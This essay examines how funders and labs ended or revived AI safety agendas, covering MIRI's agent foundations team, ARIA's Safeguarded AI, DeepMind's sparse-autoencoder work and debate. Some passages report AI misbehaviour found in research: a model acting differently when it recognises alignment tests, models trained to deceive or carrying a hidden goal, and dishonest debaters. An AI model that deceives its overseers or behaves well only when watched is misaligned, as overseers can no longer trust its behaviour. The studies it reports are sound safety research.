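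Stasch's staff told grantees that the end of support was no judgement on their performance. If a funder says this every time, other funders will learn to ignore it. Davis published a less flattering reason for not renewing one Open Philanthropy grant: it had helped only 58 Haitian farmers find seasonal work in the United States, short of its target of 150. Publishing this makes Open Philanthropy's statement that it could not evaluate Future of Research more believable, and another funder would have had good reason to assess the group for itself.

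## The closing of MIRI's agent foundations team

An organisation that employs its own researchers can end an agenda as completely as a foundation can. In June 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, announced that its agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month. MIRI had championed the agenda for more than a decade, so the decision affected more than the few people who lost their jobs.

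### What the team worked on

Researchers in agent foundations try to define mathematically what an agent is and how it could reason reliably about a world that it belongs to. Textbook models draw a fixed boundary between the agent and its environment. A real AI system is inside the world it has to model and far smaller than that world, and it runs on computers that people or the system itself can alter. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) picked out two attempts to deal with this. In Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, the boundary depends on how one chooses to divide up a physical situation. Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism describes how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses under consideration.

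Abram Demski, another member of the team, works mainly on the tiling problem, the question of when an agent that can modify itself will keep a given property, such as one that makes it safe. Suppose an AI system never takes an irreversible step without human approval, and it gets the chance to write a more capable version of itself. It can't predict everything the new version will do, so it has to trust its successor on general grounds, such as an understanding of the successor's goals.

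A theorem by the logician Martin Löb limits how far an agent can rely on formal proof to decide whether to trust its successors. It implies that a consistent proof system can't prove, as a general rule, that whatever it proves is true. In the simplest version of the problem, an agent can therefore vouch only for successors that use a weaker system than its own. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski writes that tiling results, which concern this kind of trust, might also show when people can justifiably trust an AI.

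### The separate programme that failed

Agent foundations was MIRI's main line of research from 2013. In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to a different programme, which needed more engineering and was mostly kept secret. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, described the programme's aim as a new and practical basis for AI that people could align. It would not depend on gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections that trains nearly all current AI models. The agent foundations researchers continued their work alongside the new programme.

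In December 2020 Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He could not say whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Lack of money was an unlikely cause, since MIRI spent about $7.4 million that year and had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy alone. A funder who reads two reports a year is even less likely than the people running a project to work out why it has stalled.

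Soares stopped because he thought the project was too slow to meet the deadline the field faced and should make way for one with a real chance. He and many others at MIRI still hoped that someone could rescue the work by finding out what they had done wrong, but MIRI acknowledged in the same update that a rescue would take time from the search for something better. Some staff tried to rescue the work anyway, some explored other ideas, and some left because the work they were suited to was ending. MIRI continued to support the programme on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022.

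The rescue seems to have failed. In the online discussion of MIRI's fundraiser (MIRI, 2025), an employee gave the personal view that a research push dated there to 2020 and 2021, probably the end of the same programme, had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The employee called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk" that had done a lot of good research and shaped later discussion of agency. MIRI ended one line of work because it had failed, and a few years later ended another that at least some of its staff considered a success.

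### The decision to part with the team

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, described a change of strategy in an update. MIRI's leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time. They had become slightly more hopeful about governments, because the public and policymakers were taking warnings of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. MIRI would now put policy and communication ahead of research and press for an international halt to the development of AI smarter than people. In autumn 2023, MIRI had asked most of its researchers how soon they expected human-level AI, and the median answer was nine years.

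Bourgon noted that the agent foundations team had stayed the same size and that MIRI had not tried to expand it. In effect, the team's work had continued for years at a small scale, so its slow progress is weak evidence of what a larger group could have done.

In its June newsletter, MIRI said that Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it inside the organisation. As AI advanced, they had grown more doubtful that such work could produce significant results in time.

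MIRI's leaders had considered moving the team to different problems or keeping it through fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity receives a project's donations and handles its administration while the project runs itself. MIRI had such an arrangement with AI Impacts. The team would have been funded by donations restricted to its work, so sponsorship would probably have required little from MIRI except staff time. The newsletter's only explanation for turning sponsorship down was that parting ways "made the most sense".

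Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained more fully in the comments that the leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to want to keep supporting it themselves, although he thought it good that the work existed. MIRI would still sponsor some other alignment research, and it was open to projects that would be valuable only if governments imposed a pause.

Lisa Thiergart, a colleague of Bourgon's, had already recorded her disagreement with the new strategy in his update. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium and long term, and she wanted MIRI to use its agent foundations experience to build theoretical frameworks for safety standards. That work could have given the team a different focus while letting the theorists keep using much of their mathematics, so the pivot penalty might have been modest if they had been willing to switch.

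### What happened to the researchers

Demski wrote his account a little over a month after he lost his job. In the first half of 2024, he had spent much of his research time on the decision process, and later on grant applications and looking for a job. If this took half his time for six months, he lost three months of work. By the earlier estimate, the archive would have taken each member of a team about five weeks.

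He had no new funding yet, so he set up a page on Patreon, where supporters make regular payments. He wanted funding from many people who valued his work, rather than having to keep justifying it in grant applications. One commenter pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest level to earn a salary. Others told him to add higher levels, and someone soon signed up for $500. If that is a monthly payment, he would need 25 such supporters to earn $150,000 a year.

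People inside and outside MIRI had advised Demski to continue roughly the same research, and he planned to. The closure did not free him for other work, and fundraising replaced some of his research.

He also criticised MIRI's secrecy. He accepted that some work should be private, mainly work that could make AI dangerously more capable, but highly secretive research had left him somewhat burned out. At MIRI there was always an idea that something would happen if the researchers found something good enough, but he never learned what that would be. He also thought that secret research is much slower because it lacks the feedback that public research gets, though some at MIRI disagreed. The 2017 programme fits his view, since it was mostly secret and left outsiders little to build on, but it may equally have failed because its theory was wrong.

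The others, including Garrabrant, were to continue as independent researchers. A supporter who had spent a few weeks trying to arrange fiscal sponsorship reported that it would probably work for most of them, but that they had not agreed on a leader or an agenda. Some readers did not see this as a problem, and preferred an umbrella organisation that would house individual researchers and let any common agenda emerge later.

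### How orderly the exit was

MIRI explained its decision better than many foundations do. It praised the team's work and said the problem was too little time. A funder who expects transformative AI in 30 years can therefore tell that much of MIRI's reasoning doesn't apply to them.

MIRI handled notice less well. The team knew for months that its future was in question, but it had no decision to plan around. Outsiders had almost no warning. Bourgon had promised in the update to continue the alignment research programmes, and MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeated that support for technical research was continuing. A foundation that might have taken over the team learned in June that the team would need a new home by July.

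Neither the June newsletter nor Demski's post mentions severance pay or an exit grant, though MIRI may have paid something privately. It could probably have afforded to, since an automatic summary of its end-of-year update (MIRI, 2024) put its reserves at about two years of spending. Six months' salary would have let Demski do research while funders considered his applications.

The team had published much of its work, so the written record is good in that respect. But the first comment on the June announcement asked for a postmortem on agent foundations at MIRI, which could have listed the approaches that the researchers had tried and dropped. By then the people who could write it were busy looking for money. MIRI also didn't say what would lead it to resume the work.

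### AFFINE and the money that came back

Funding for agent foundations returned in 2025, in small amounts and to several recipients. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) includes these:

| Recipient | Amount | Charity that receives the money |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), technical research | $165,000 | Ashgro |
| AFFINE, algorithm design | $79,000 | Ashgro |
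| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 | Half MIRI, half Ashgro |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory | $140,000 | Ashgro |

The Eisenstat programme is named after Sam Eisenstat, a mathematician who has worked at MIRI. Kosoy leads the laboratory. The four grants total $977,000, about 3 per cent of the round. Neither Garrabrant nor Demski is named in the list, so it does not show who was paying them.

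MIRI had declined to be the whole team's fiscal sponsor, but a year later it was receiving half the money for one mathematician's programme. Soares and Bourgon sat on the six-member panel that supplied the largest share of that grant. The published figures don't show how each evaluator voted, but Soares's doubts about the agenda did not stop the panel from funding the mathematician.

The fund's method may suit an agenda that its best-known host has dropped. Each evaluator estimates how much good another dollar to each applicant would do, and the process favours projects that excite at least one evaluator over those that all of them mildly like. A fund that used average scores might well have given agent foundations less.

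In 2026 AFFINE held a month-long seminar in the Czech Republic for thirty people, most with a scientific or technical background. Demski and Kosoy were among the mentors. The organisers wanted participants to think about the alignment problem as a whole, without pressure to produce anything. At first the participants didn't believe this and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. They stopped when the organisers told them plainly that nobody expected significant progress within a month. Good mentors were scarce, so participants did much of the teaching themselves, using an app to list the topics they could explain.

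About a month after the seminar, participants gave it an average of 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend it and 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of alignment. The organisers tell readers not to take these numbers seriously. People who choose to spend a month at a seminar will usually rate it highly, and there was no comparison group. A more useful figure would be how many of the thirty are working on agent foundations in two years' time, though some never meant to because they work in governance or public communication.

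AFFINE has planned a second seminar for January and wants to add a longer fellowship and, eventually, a hub that supports several research organisations. To prepare for this, its three core organisers asked donors for two months' pay at the minimum wage.

This is far from a concentrated rescue. At a hypothetical salary of $150,000 a year, AFFINE's two grants would pay one researcher for about 20 months. The fund gave them for research, so it is unclear whether any of the money paid for the seminar. AFFINE is closer to a warm core that also recruits. Newcomers spend a month beside people who did the original work, which is the kind of contact scientists needed before they could copy the laser Collins studied.

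Agent foundations may also be easier to restart than most agendas. One forum history divides MIRI's work on it into three eras, beginning in 2001, 2014 and 2017. The people changed almost completely from one era to the next, but in the writer's view all three had the same aim. The suggested explanation is that questions about agency arise naturally for anyone who thinks hard about the subject, so each group came to them independently. If so, MIRI's exit did less damage than it seems. But MIRI paid the second and third groups, and a fourth would have to find other funding.

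### Whether MIRI should have kept the team

When the supporter who later looked for a fiscal sponsor first heard of the decision, they drafted an open letter against it, arguing that AI systems might soon be able to do much of the work of alignment research and that this agenda ought to be ready when they could. By 2026 that prediction looked reasonable. AFFINE's organisers quote Demski as saying that Claude 4.8 was a tipping point after which he felt able to keep making progress, and they found the later model Fable much better at technical mathematics. These impressions come from people who want others to join them. If the impressions are accurate, one of the events that the upkeep rule depends on happened about two years after the team left. Demski was still working on the subject then, so less readiness was lost than the supporter had feared.

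Other readers found it strange that an organisation campaigning for a halt would drop research the halt was supposed to make time for. One wrote that the benefit of a pause comes from using the extra time. Another saw little point in a year's delay if nobody did useful alignment research during it.

The stopping model partly supports them. If a sound agent foundations programme has a breakthrough rate of 0.02 a year, as in the earlier example of Alice, its chance of success is about 16 per cent over the nine years that MIRI's researchers expected to have. With another twenty years, the chance rises to 44 per cent.

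MIRI's position is more consistent than these readers allowed. Its leaders wanted a halt that would last a very long time, and by the end of 2024 MIRI (2024) thought extinction extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research. Without a halt, MIRI expected the team's work to come too late. A warm core is most useful in a short pause, which MIRI was not asking for. But MIRI can't choose how long a pause lasts, and governments may find a short one easier to agree on.

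Soares and Yudkowsky also believe that people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence. They would use a pause to enhance human cognition and leave alignment to the enhanced people. On that view, even a long pause would not make the team's work urgent. One reader replied that the enhanced people would presumably want as much earlier work as possible.

The person who wrote the unpublished letter changed their mind after talking to the team. As a separate organisation, the team could raise money, choose its research and control its budget, which seemed healthier than staying with an employer that had lost hope. Another reader thought that funders who disliked MIRI's politics would find the research easier to support outside MIRI. The MIRI employee who reviewed its record in 2025 concluded that projects hardly ever succeed without an owner who has a clear vision, which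 also favours separation because this project's owners had stopped believing in it.

Becoming independent was probably right in the long run, but the researchers had to spend their own time on the move. Ashgro can do a project's accounts, but the researchers still have to raise the money for their salaries. MIRI could have sponsored the group for a year and given it a final grant while it looked for a permanent home.

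### The effect on the agenda's reputation

A researcher whom MIRI used to fund thought the damage went beyond the team. In a reply to Wentworth's essay on the field, this researcher argued that MIRI had pioneered and promoted the agenda, so when it more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that all approaches of that kind were doomed. The researcher also thought that MIRI's general pessimism made matters worse, and that people might as well assume the pessimism is wrong, since nothing will work anyway if it is right.

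The same researcher blamed part of the disappointing record on MIRI itself, describing it as badly organised, prone to groupthink and too little interested in existing learning theory, complexity theory and control theory. If so, the stall was more the team's fault than the idea's. The researcher has a programme in the same tradition, and so has a reason to want the idea judged separately from the team.

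Confusion between MIRI's two programmes may have added to the effect. After the December 2020 statement, one forum writer described MIRI as giving up on its current approach to agent foundations. MIRI replied that it was scaling back the 2017 programme and was still working on agent foundations. A grantmaker who remembers only the words "largely failed" could easily apply them to the agent foundations researchers by mistake.

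Nobody seems to have measured whether interest in agent foundations fell after the closure. Arb Research's Shallow Review lists ten papers under agent foundations and four under tiling agents, so the work continues, but these figures can't show a decline without a comparable count from before the closure.

How much another funder should infer from MIRI's exit depends on why MIRI lost hope. Its leaders were pessimistic about most alignment proposals, so they might have dropped a sound agenda almost as readily as a hopeless one. If they would have dropped 90 per cent of viable agendas and 95 per cent of hopeless ones, a funder who gave this agenda a 30 per cent chance of being viable should lower that to 29 per cent. But the leaders also knew the work better than nearly anyone, and people rarely abandon their own projects lightly. If they would have dropped only 40 per cent of viable agendas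 and 90 per cent of hopeless ones, the same funder's estimate should fall from 30 to 16 per cent.

MIRI's stated reason, lack of time, fits the first set of numbers better, though MIRI may have concluded that the work was too slow from watching it closely. Garrabrant and Demski watched it just as closely and chose to continue. A grantmaker could ask both sides which approaches had failed and why, since their answers would be better evidence than the closure.

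## Cuts to Safeguarded AI and sparse autoencoders, and new money for debate

When MIRI parted with its agent foundations team, it published little about which approaches had failed. Two organisations that cut safety research in 2025 explained their decisions in more detail. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) cancelled an £18 million competition, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team scaled back work on a technique that had taken up much of its previous year. Meanwhile debate, an agenda that had stalled on a theoretical problem after its early experiments, attracted new theoretical work, government funding and later a share of a $160 million grant.

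### ARIA's cancelled competition

The Safeguarded AI programme's original plan was to keep powerful AI inside a secure facility and let out only products, such as a controller for an electricity grid, that came with a mathematical guarantee of safety. A "gatekeeper" system would check the guarantee. ARIA hoped that working examples would build a consensus that companies should deploy powerful AI only in this way.

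The programme had three parts: tools for writing and checking proofs, machine learning, and applications. The machine-learning part would adapt AI systems to use the tools. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals dated 25 June, offered a single grant of £18 million, about 30 per cent of the programme's budget, to a British nonprofit for work from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. Applications were due on 1 October, could run to 50 pages, and had to show that other funders would add at least £3.6 million. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the agency had already paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals.

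ARIA stopped the competition close to the deadline, so it probably made the decision around September. David Dalrymple, the programme director, gave his reasons in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview that ARIA published on 28 November. Each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, showed the same trend. He now thought that ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities the £18 million was supposed to develop.

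Dalrymple had not realised that he could stop the competition. When he told a colleague and the agency's chief technology officer that he would probably choose none of the applicants, the technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed on a call soon afterwards. The technology officer was not running the competition, and remedies for sunk-cost bias are designed to bring in challenges from people in that position.

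Nobody had started the main machine-learning work, so the cancellation is no evidence about whether it would have succeeded. In the stopping model, the chance that the agenda is viable (p) stayed the same, and the value of success (V) fell. Suppose, with invented figures, that a team was sure to succeed after two years, and that each year Britain had the capability before commercial models supplied it was worth £15 million. If commercial models took four years to supply it, the grant would buy a two-year lead worth £30 million. If they took two and a half years, the lead would be six months, worth £7.5 million, which is less than the grant's £18 million cost.

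A funder can check for this risk before it makes a grant. ARIA's call asked applicants to measure how well off-the-shelf tools already performed, and to predict how their measures would change over two years, allowing for general progress in AI. A team that cannot forecast a lead over the next generation of commercial models has a weak case for a two-year grant, even if its people are very good.

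ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools. Nora Ammann's new thesis for the programme, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), describes an open-source toolkit that many AI agents would use to write software and prove that it meets its specification. A small trusted program checks each proof, so nobody has to trust the agent that wrote it. Ammann, formerly the programme's technical specialist and now its director, chose cybersecurity as the first application. ARIA is inviting teams to build security software in eight-week cycles, with a separate team attacking the results.

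Dalrymple also hoped that AI companies would train their next models on the toolkit, since a proof checker is hard to cheat. This training would make the tools more useful, but it would also make the models more capable, which some safety funders would consider a drawback.

Ammann gave a second reason for the change, one Dalrymple had not mentioned in November. International agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, Ammann said, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. ARIA had introduced the November interview by saying its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged. Six months later the programme had put aside one of its main aims, so the retreat was larger than the first explanation suggested.

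The argument from faster AI progress also applies to only part of the grant's purpose. ARIA had wanted to create a secure nonprofit whose board would serve the public interest, and it let applicants use up to 40 of their 50 pages to explain how the organisation would run. Commercial models can't provide such an organisation, and outsiders may not always have access to the best models. Resolution, Geoffrey Irving's alignment organisation, expects developers to withhold some leading models from general use for significant periods.

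The applicants lost the most. If each of the five funded teams had four members, together they spent nearly six person-years on proposals that nobody would judge. ARIA paid for that time, but its accounts of the pivot don't cover what the teams did next. The proposals could still be useful. Ammann says it is an open question whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, and if they don't, a separate and secure organisation would look valuable again. ARIA could have asked the teams for permission to publish their technical plans, which ran to ten pages at most, and said it would reopen the competition if models stopped being reasonably steerable.

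### DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

A language model represents each piece of text as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A single number rarely corresponds to one concept, because the model spreads many concepts across the same numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a much larger set of components, or latents, using only a few at a time. Researchers hoped that each latent would match a concept a person could recognise, and that the full set would list the concepts the model represents.

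Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. At first it judged progress by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed the activations for a given number of active latents. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Nanda (2025), recalled that he had not learned much in the first half of 2024. Reconstruction accuracy improved, but nobody knew how high it had to be for the tool to be useful.

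The team then chose a task it could describe without mentioning interpretability, which was to detect users who want help with something harmful, even when they disguise the request. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in 2025. The baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each activation. The researchers compared it with detectors that used one latent or a few. They trained both kinds on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's smaller open models, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with disguises that they had left out of the training set.

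They expected the probe to do better on familiar prompts and the autoencoder to do better on unfamiliar ones. A detector that relies on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

The probe scored about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, on a scale where 1 means a detector always rates a harmful prompt above a harmless one. Detectors with a single latent did worse, although the best came close in some cases. Detectors with five or more latents were almost perfect on familiar prompts but less accurate on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of the prediction. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations narrowed the gap but did not close it.

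The autoencoders also discarded useful information. A probe trained on the rebuilt activations scored 0.002 lower than one trained on the originals when the test prompts were familiar, and 0.048 lower when they were unfamiliar. A monitor for dangerous requests has to work on unfamiliar prompts, because people keep finding new ways to disguise such requests.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the autoencoders. One of the best latents for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected the data, which also helped the linear probe. Without the autoencoder, the probe might have learned the same accidental pattern and failed on new prompts. Other researchers had found such patterns by simpler means, so the team thought it could probably have found this one without the autoencoder, given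 more time.

Smith and colleagues wrote that this result alone would not have made them change course. Other groups had reported disappointing results from using autoencoders to make a model forget something, steer its behaviour or detect deception, and the few clear successes seemed contrived. If four weak results were each 1.5 times as likely when a method will never be a breakthrough as when it will, together they would lower the estimated chance of a breakthrough from 50 per cent to about 16 per cent. The true fall would be smaller because the tests resembled one another.

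The team concluded that the field had invested somewhat too much in sparse autoencoders. It did not declare them useless, and said it might return to them if, for example, there was progress on their known faults or an especially promising new direction.

### Objections to the DeepMind result

Sam Marks, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, thought the test showed less than the team claimed. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce a detector that works better on unfamiliar prompts. The test examined whether detectors generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether autoencoders find the right concepts. He also said that a probe used only as a classifier explains nothing about the model, so when such a probe performs better, the result counts more against interpretability in general than against autoencoders.

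The team answered that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, and that autoencoders should be good at it but lost by a clear margin. It added that if autoencoders were a great advance, people should not have such trouble finding uses for them.

Marks and the team disagree mainly about how often researchers will lack labelled examples. A linear probe needs them, and the DeepMind test supplied thousands. Marks expects most of the value of interpretability to come from cases where nobody can collect labels. For example, a model might report what it believes, or what it thinks the human believes. The two usually match on questions that people can answer, and on harder questions nobody knows which answer to label as honest. An autoencoder might separate the two mechanisms without labels. Another commenter doubted that the problem would arise often if people worked as hard on creating data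 as they now do on interpretability.

In his own example, Marks had used autoencoders to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it predicted people's occupations, without any data that isolated gender. Deleting gendered words later proved to work well on the same task. He accepted that this made the task less impressive, but still thought the approach could work on harder cases. He also granted that anyone who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts should lower their expectations considerably.

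A funder could test his position by choosing a task where people know the right answer but withhold the labels from both methods. If autoencoders still did worse, the main remaining argument for using them as detectors would be gone.

### The pragmatic programme

Nobody on the DeepMind team had to leave the field. They turned to comparing models before and after training, and to studying models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason at length before answering. The team had already released its trained autoencoders for the Gemma models, so outsiders could continue the work without repeating the most expensive step. The cut did little harm to anyone, which may be one reason the researchers could be so frank about it.

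By December 2025 the team had developed the change into a general approach, set out in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Under this approach, researchers should pick a task that gives objective feedback today and stands in for a safety goal they cannot yet study, and try the simplest method first. They may explore freely for a fixed period (about two weeks in the team's own practice), but should then look for a task that would confirm what they think they have found.

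The team's favourite example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not appear to misbehave in any of Anthropic's alignment tests, because it had become good at recognising them. Researchers took the difference between its activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user, and subtracted it while the model ran. The model then misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases. Despite years of work on autoencoders, they did no better than this simple subtraction.

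One drawback of this approach, which follows from Wentworth's argument about easy problems, is that a team that abandons whatever can't produce a measurable result soon will tend to abandon the hard parts of alignment. Google DeepMind's researchers reply that they are sceptical of long-term projects with no milestones, and that they particularly value work that is useful within two to five years, in case powerful AI arrives that soon. They call the complete reverse-engineering of models one bet among several and do not ask everyone to stop pursuing it. A funder who expects powerful AI later, or who thinks today's models are poor stand-ins for later ones, has less reason to follow them.

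Researchers still use autoencoders for discovery. Nanda says autoencoders are "pretty great" when researchers don't know what they are looking for, but do worse than simpler methods when they do. His team credits them with helping to find that a model plans ahead, that it distinguishes people it has information about from those it doesn't, and that one model had a goal its trainers had hidden in it. Marks says searching the training data was also a good way to find that goal. Anthropic's researchers built a related tool that maps how a model's concepts influence one another, and some skeptics of autoencoders like it as a source of hypotheses.

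### Debate and the flaw that nobody could find

Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, is a proposal for supervising AI on questions too hard for its supervisors. In 2018 Irving and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested training two copies of one system to debate each other and rewarding the more convincing one. When one debater makes a complicated claim, the other attacks its weakest step, and they keep breaking that step down until it is simple enough for the judge to check, so the judge need not follow the whole argument. The method works if exposing a lie is easier than defending one.

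OpenAI first tried debate with people. Irving told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that Beth Barnes had human debaters argue over the answers to physics problems before a judge who had not seen the problems. She kept finding and fixing flaws in the rules until she reached one she couldn't fix. A dishonest debater could win with a long, plausible argument containing a mistake that neither side could locate, because the honest debater could say only that something was wrong.

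Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose each step of a 100-step argument looks 99 per cent likely to be sound. If the steps are independent, the whole argument has only a 37 per cent chance of being sound. But the judge wants to know which step is false, and each step on its own is almost certainly true.

Many people lost confidence in debate as a result. In a comment under *Introducing Superalignment*, a post about OpenAI's 2023 plan to control AI smarter than people, a researcher planning that work could not see why so many had "updated so heavily" on the problem. The researcher thought there had never been good reason to expect debate to scale indefinitely, but still expected it and similar methods to be a large part of aligning systems at about human level. Both sides accepted that the flaw was real, but they disagreed about how good a supervision method has to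 be to be worth having.

Irving went on to Google DeepMind and then became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. In May 2025 the institute's alignment team published an agenda in which debate was the first worked example. UK AISI proposed to write out the argument that a developer would need to show an AI system is safe, mark each gap, and give the gaps to specialists who had never worked on alignment. For debate, a developer would have to defend four claims:

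- The training taught the systems to play the debate game well.
- Playing the game well produces correct answers.
- The systems behave in use as they did in training.
- Being correct most of the time is safe enough.

The team also had a new protocol, prover-estimator debate, to deal with obfuscated arguments. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, gives each part a probability instead of having to find the false one. In the 100-step example, ratings of 99 per cent for each step would together give the judge reason to doubt the conclusion.

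The same example shows a remaining weakness in the protocol. If the estimator rates each step at 99.9 per cent, the whole argument is 90 per cent likely to be sound. The verdict therefore depends on a difference of less than one percentage point per step, which no system could estimate reliably. The researchers need to assume that the answer is stable, meaning that small errors like this do not change it, but they expect most real arguments to contain at least one unstable step. They list three open problems: finding ways to weaken this assumption, the risk that a model might avoid exploring good strategies in training, and the possibility that human judges make systematic mistakes.

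A commenter who did not expect debate to work still welcomed the agenda because many of the problems it covers would be worth solving anyway, and the team agreed that this mattered. This makes the agenda a safer investment than it looks.

In 2026 Irving told 80,000 Hours that the obfuscated arguments problem still had no good solution. He also said that current models can argue back and forth for only a couple of turns before their accuracy collapses, whereas people can keep going for hours. A funder should therefore be careful about treating weak experimental results as evidence against debate, because obfuscation would matter most in arguments longer than current models can sustain. A decisive experiment may have to wait for better models.

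### The Alignment Project and Resolution

From July 2025, the Alignment Project funded the institute's plan to give problems to outside specialists. It attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Reviewers shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Of the £27 million total, £5.6 million came from OpenAI. Grants are between £50,000 and £1 million each, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. The awards date from 20 February 2026 and went to projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

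The fund was for alignment in general more than for debate. None of the three projects UK AISI chose to describe is mainly about debate. A nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Two Stanford physicists want to make the results of training more predictable. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying the rules and information under which AI systems operate. Bergemann also co-wrote the model, discussed earlier, in which investors stop funding research too soon.

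By October 2026 the projects had run for less than eight months, so it is too early to judge them by results. In February the institute said that a second round of the fund would open in the summer, and UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* repeated this. By August, however, the institute had told applicants that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The notice did not include a reason.

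One likely reason is that many of the people who created the fund had left. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* in June that members of the institute's alignment team were joining Timaeus, a small group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn, to found a nonprofit. The nonprofit was called Sequent for a few weeks and is now called Resolution. Its founders include Irving and two colleagues from the team, and others have followed. Grantees had been told to expect an expert from that team to advise them throughout their projects, and the institute will now have to find replacements or offer less help.

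In July Coefficient Giving awarded Resolution $160 million, which its chief executive called its biggest grant for technical AI safety, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Resolution says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on hiring and how much computing it needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

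Resolution lists five areas of interest, and debate is one of three methods it names under the first. If it divided the $160 million grant evenly among the areas, and the first area's share evenly among its three methods, debate would receive about $11 million. Resolution will not divide it evenly, but $11 million is a better guide to the new money for debate than $160 million. The founders describe their work as a portfolio of bets, all of which could fail, and say they know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed.

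The grant resembles a concentrated rescue in size and aim: Resolution wants a "critical mass" of researchers and plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Unlike such a rescue, its conditional money depends mostly on growth, and neither Resolution nor Coefficient has published what result would count against debate or any other bet. An organisation can hire 60 excellent people and still be stuck on obfuscated arguments. Resolution acknowledges that it may be taking experienced researchers from other groups that need them, and it does not plan to train many beginners.

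### Whether debate had stalled

Debate had stalled in the sense that many people in the field had lost confidence in it and it had failed for years to get past its main obstacle. But it never became dormant, because Irving kept working on it through three employers. They paid for this work because they also wanted him for other things, and few founders of agendas are as easy to employ.

The institute had its new protocol and a list of precise questions by May 2025, two months before the Alignment Project opened and over a year before the Coefficient grant. This theoretical work turned a discouraging general problem into several smaller ones that a complexity theorist or a game theorist could take on, which gave funders specific research to pay for. It did not remove the obstacle, and if the stability assumption turns out to be unrealistic, the years of new work will have confirmed the pessimists'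 view at much greater cost, although the results on other questions would remain.

For a funder deciding whether to revive another agenda, this order of events suggests paying one or two theorists to restate the problem before paying for a large team. Two theorists for a year cost $300,000, at $150,000 each. If they can't break the problem into parts that outsiders understand, a larger team will probably have trouble too.

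### Comparing the decisions

In each of the three cases, people close to the work made or shaped the decision, and they had something else to do afterwards:

| | Where the decision-makers went next | Who bore the cost | What remains unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI's machine-learning phase | Kept the £18 million for tooling | Up to five funded teams and any other applicants | The teams' proposals and what became of them |
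| Sparse autoencoders | Stayed in their jobs on other projects | Outside researchers who had built on the method | How much the team spent |
| Debate | Founded Resolution with a far larger budget | Applicants waiting for a second round | What result would end the work |

Two of the decisions may have been so quick because Dalrymple and Nanda had plenty of other work to turn to, unlike the managers with a single drug in Guedj and Scharfstein's study. ARIA stopped its competition after a conversation and a call, and DeepMind's researchers made sparse autoencoders a lower priority after roughly a year.

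Another funder should also draw different conclusions from the three cases. ARIA's cancellation is relevant to whether to pay now for skills that commercial models will soon have, but has little bearing on whether machine learning can help write proofs. DeepMind's results should make a funder ask any team building a detector to beat a linear probe first, but they are much less informative about tools for exploring a model. Coefficient's grant is good evidence that it trusts Irving and his colleagues, but only weak evidence that it believes in debate.

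These cases are unusually easy to study because the people running them write in public. Nanda's team published its failed predictions along with the numbers, and a forum moderator gave the report extra prominence partly for that reason. Dalrymple described how he changed his mind, and the institute listed the gaps in its own argument. When a laboratory reassigns three people and posts nothing, or a small group runs out of money, the agenda is at best listed by name in Arb Research's Graveyard. People also find it easier to write honestly about a retreat when their salaries are safe, so the published cases are probably more orderly than most.

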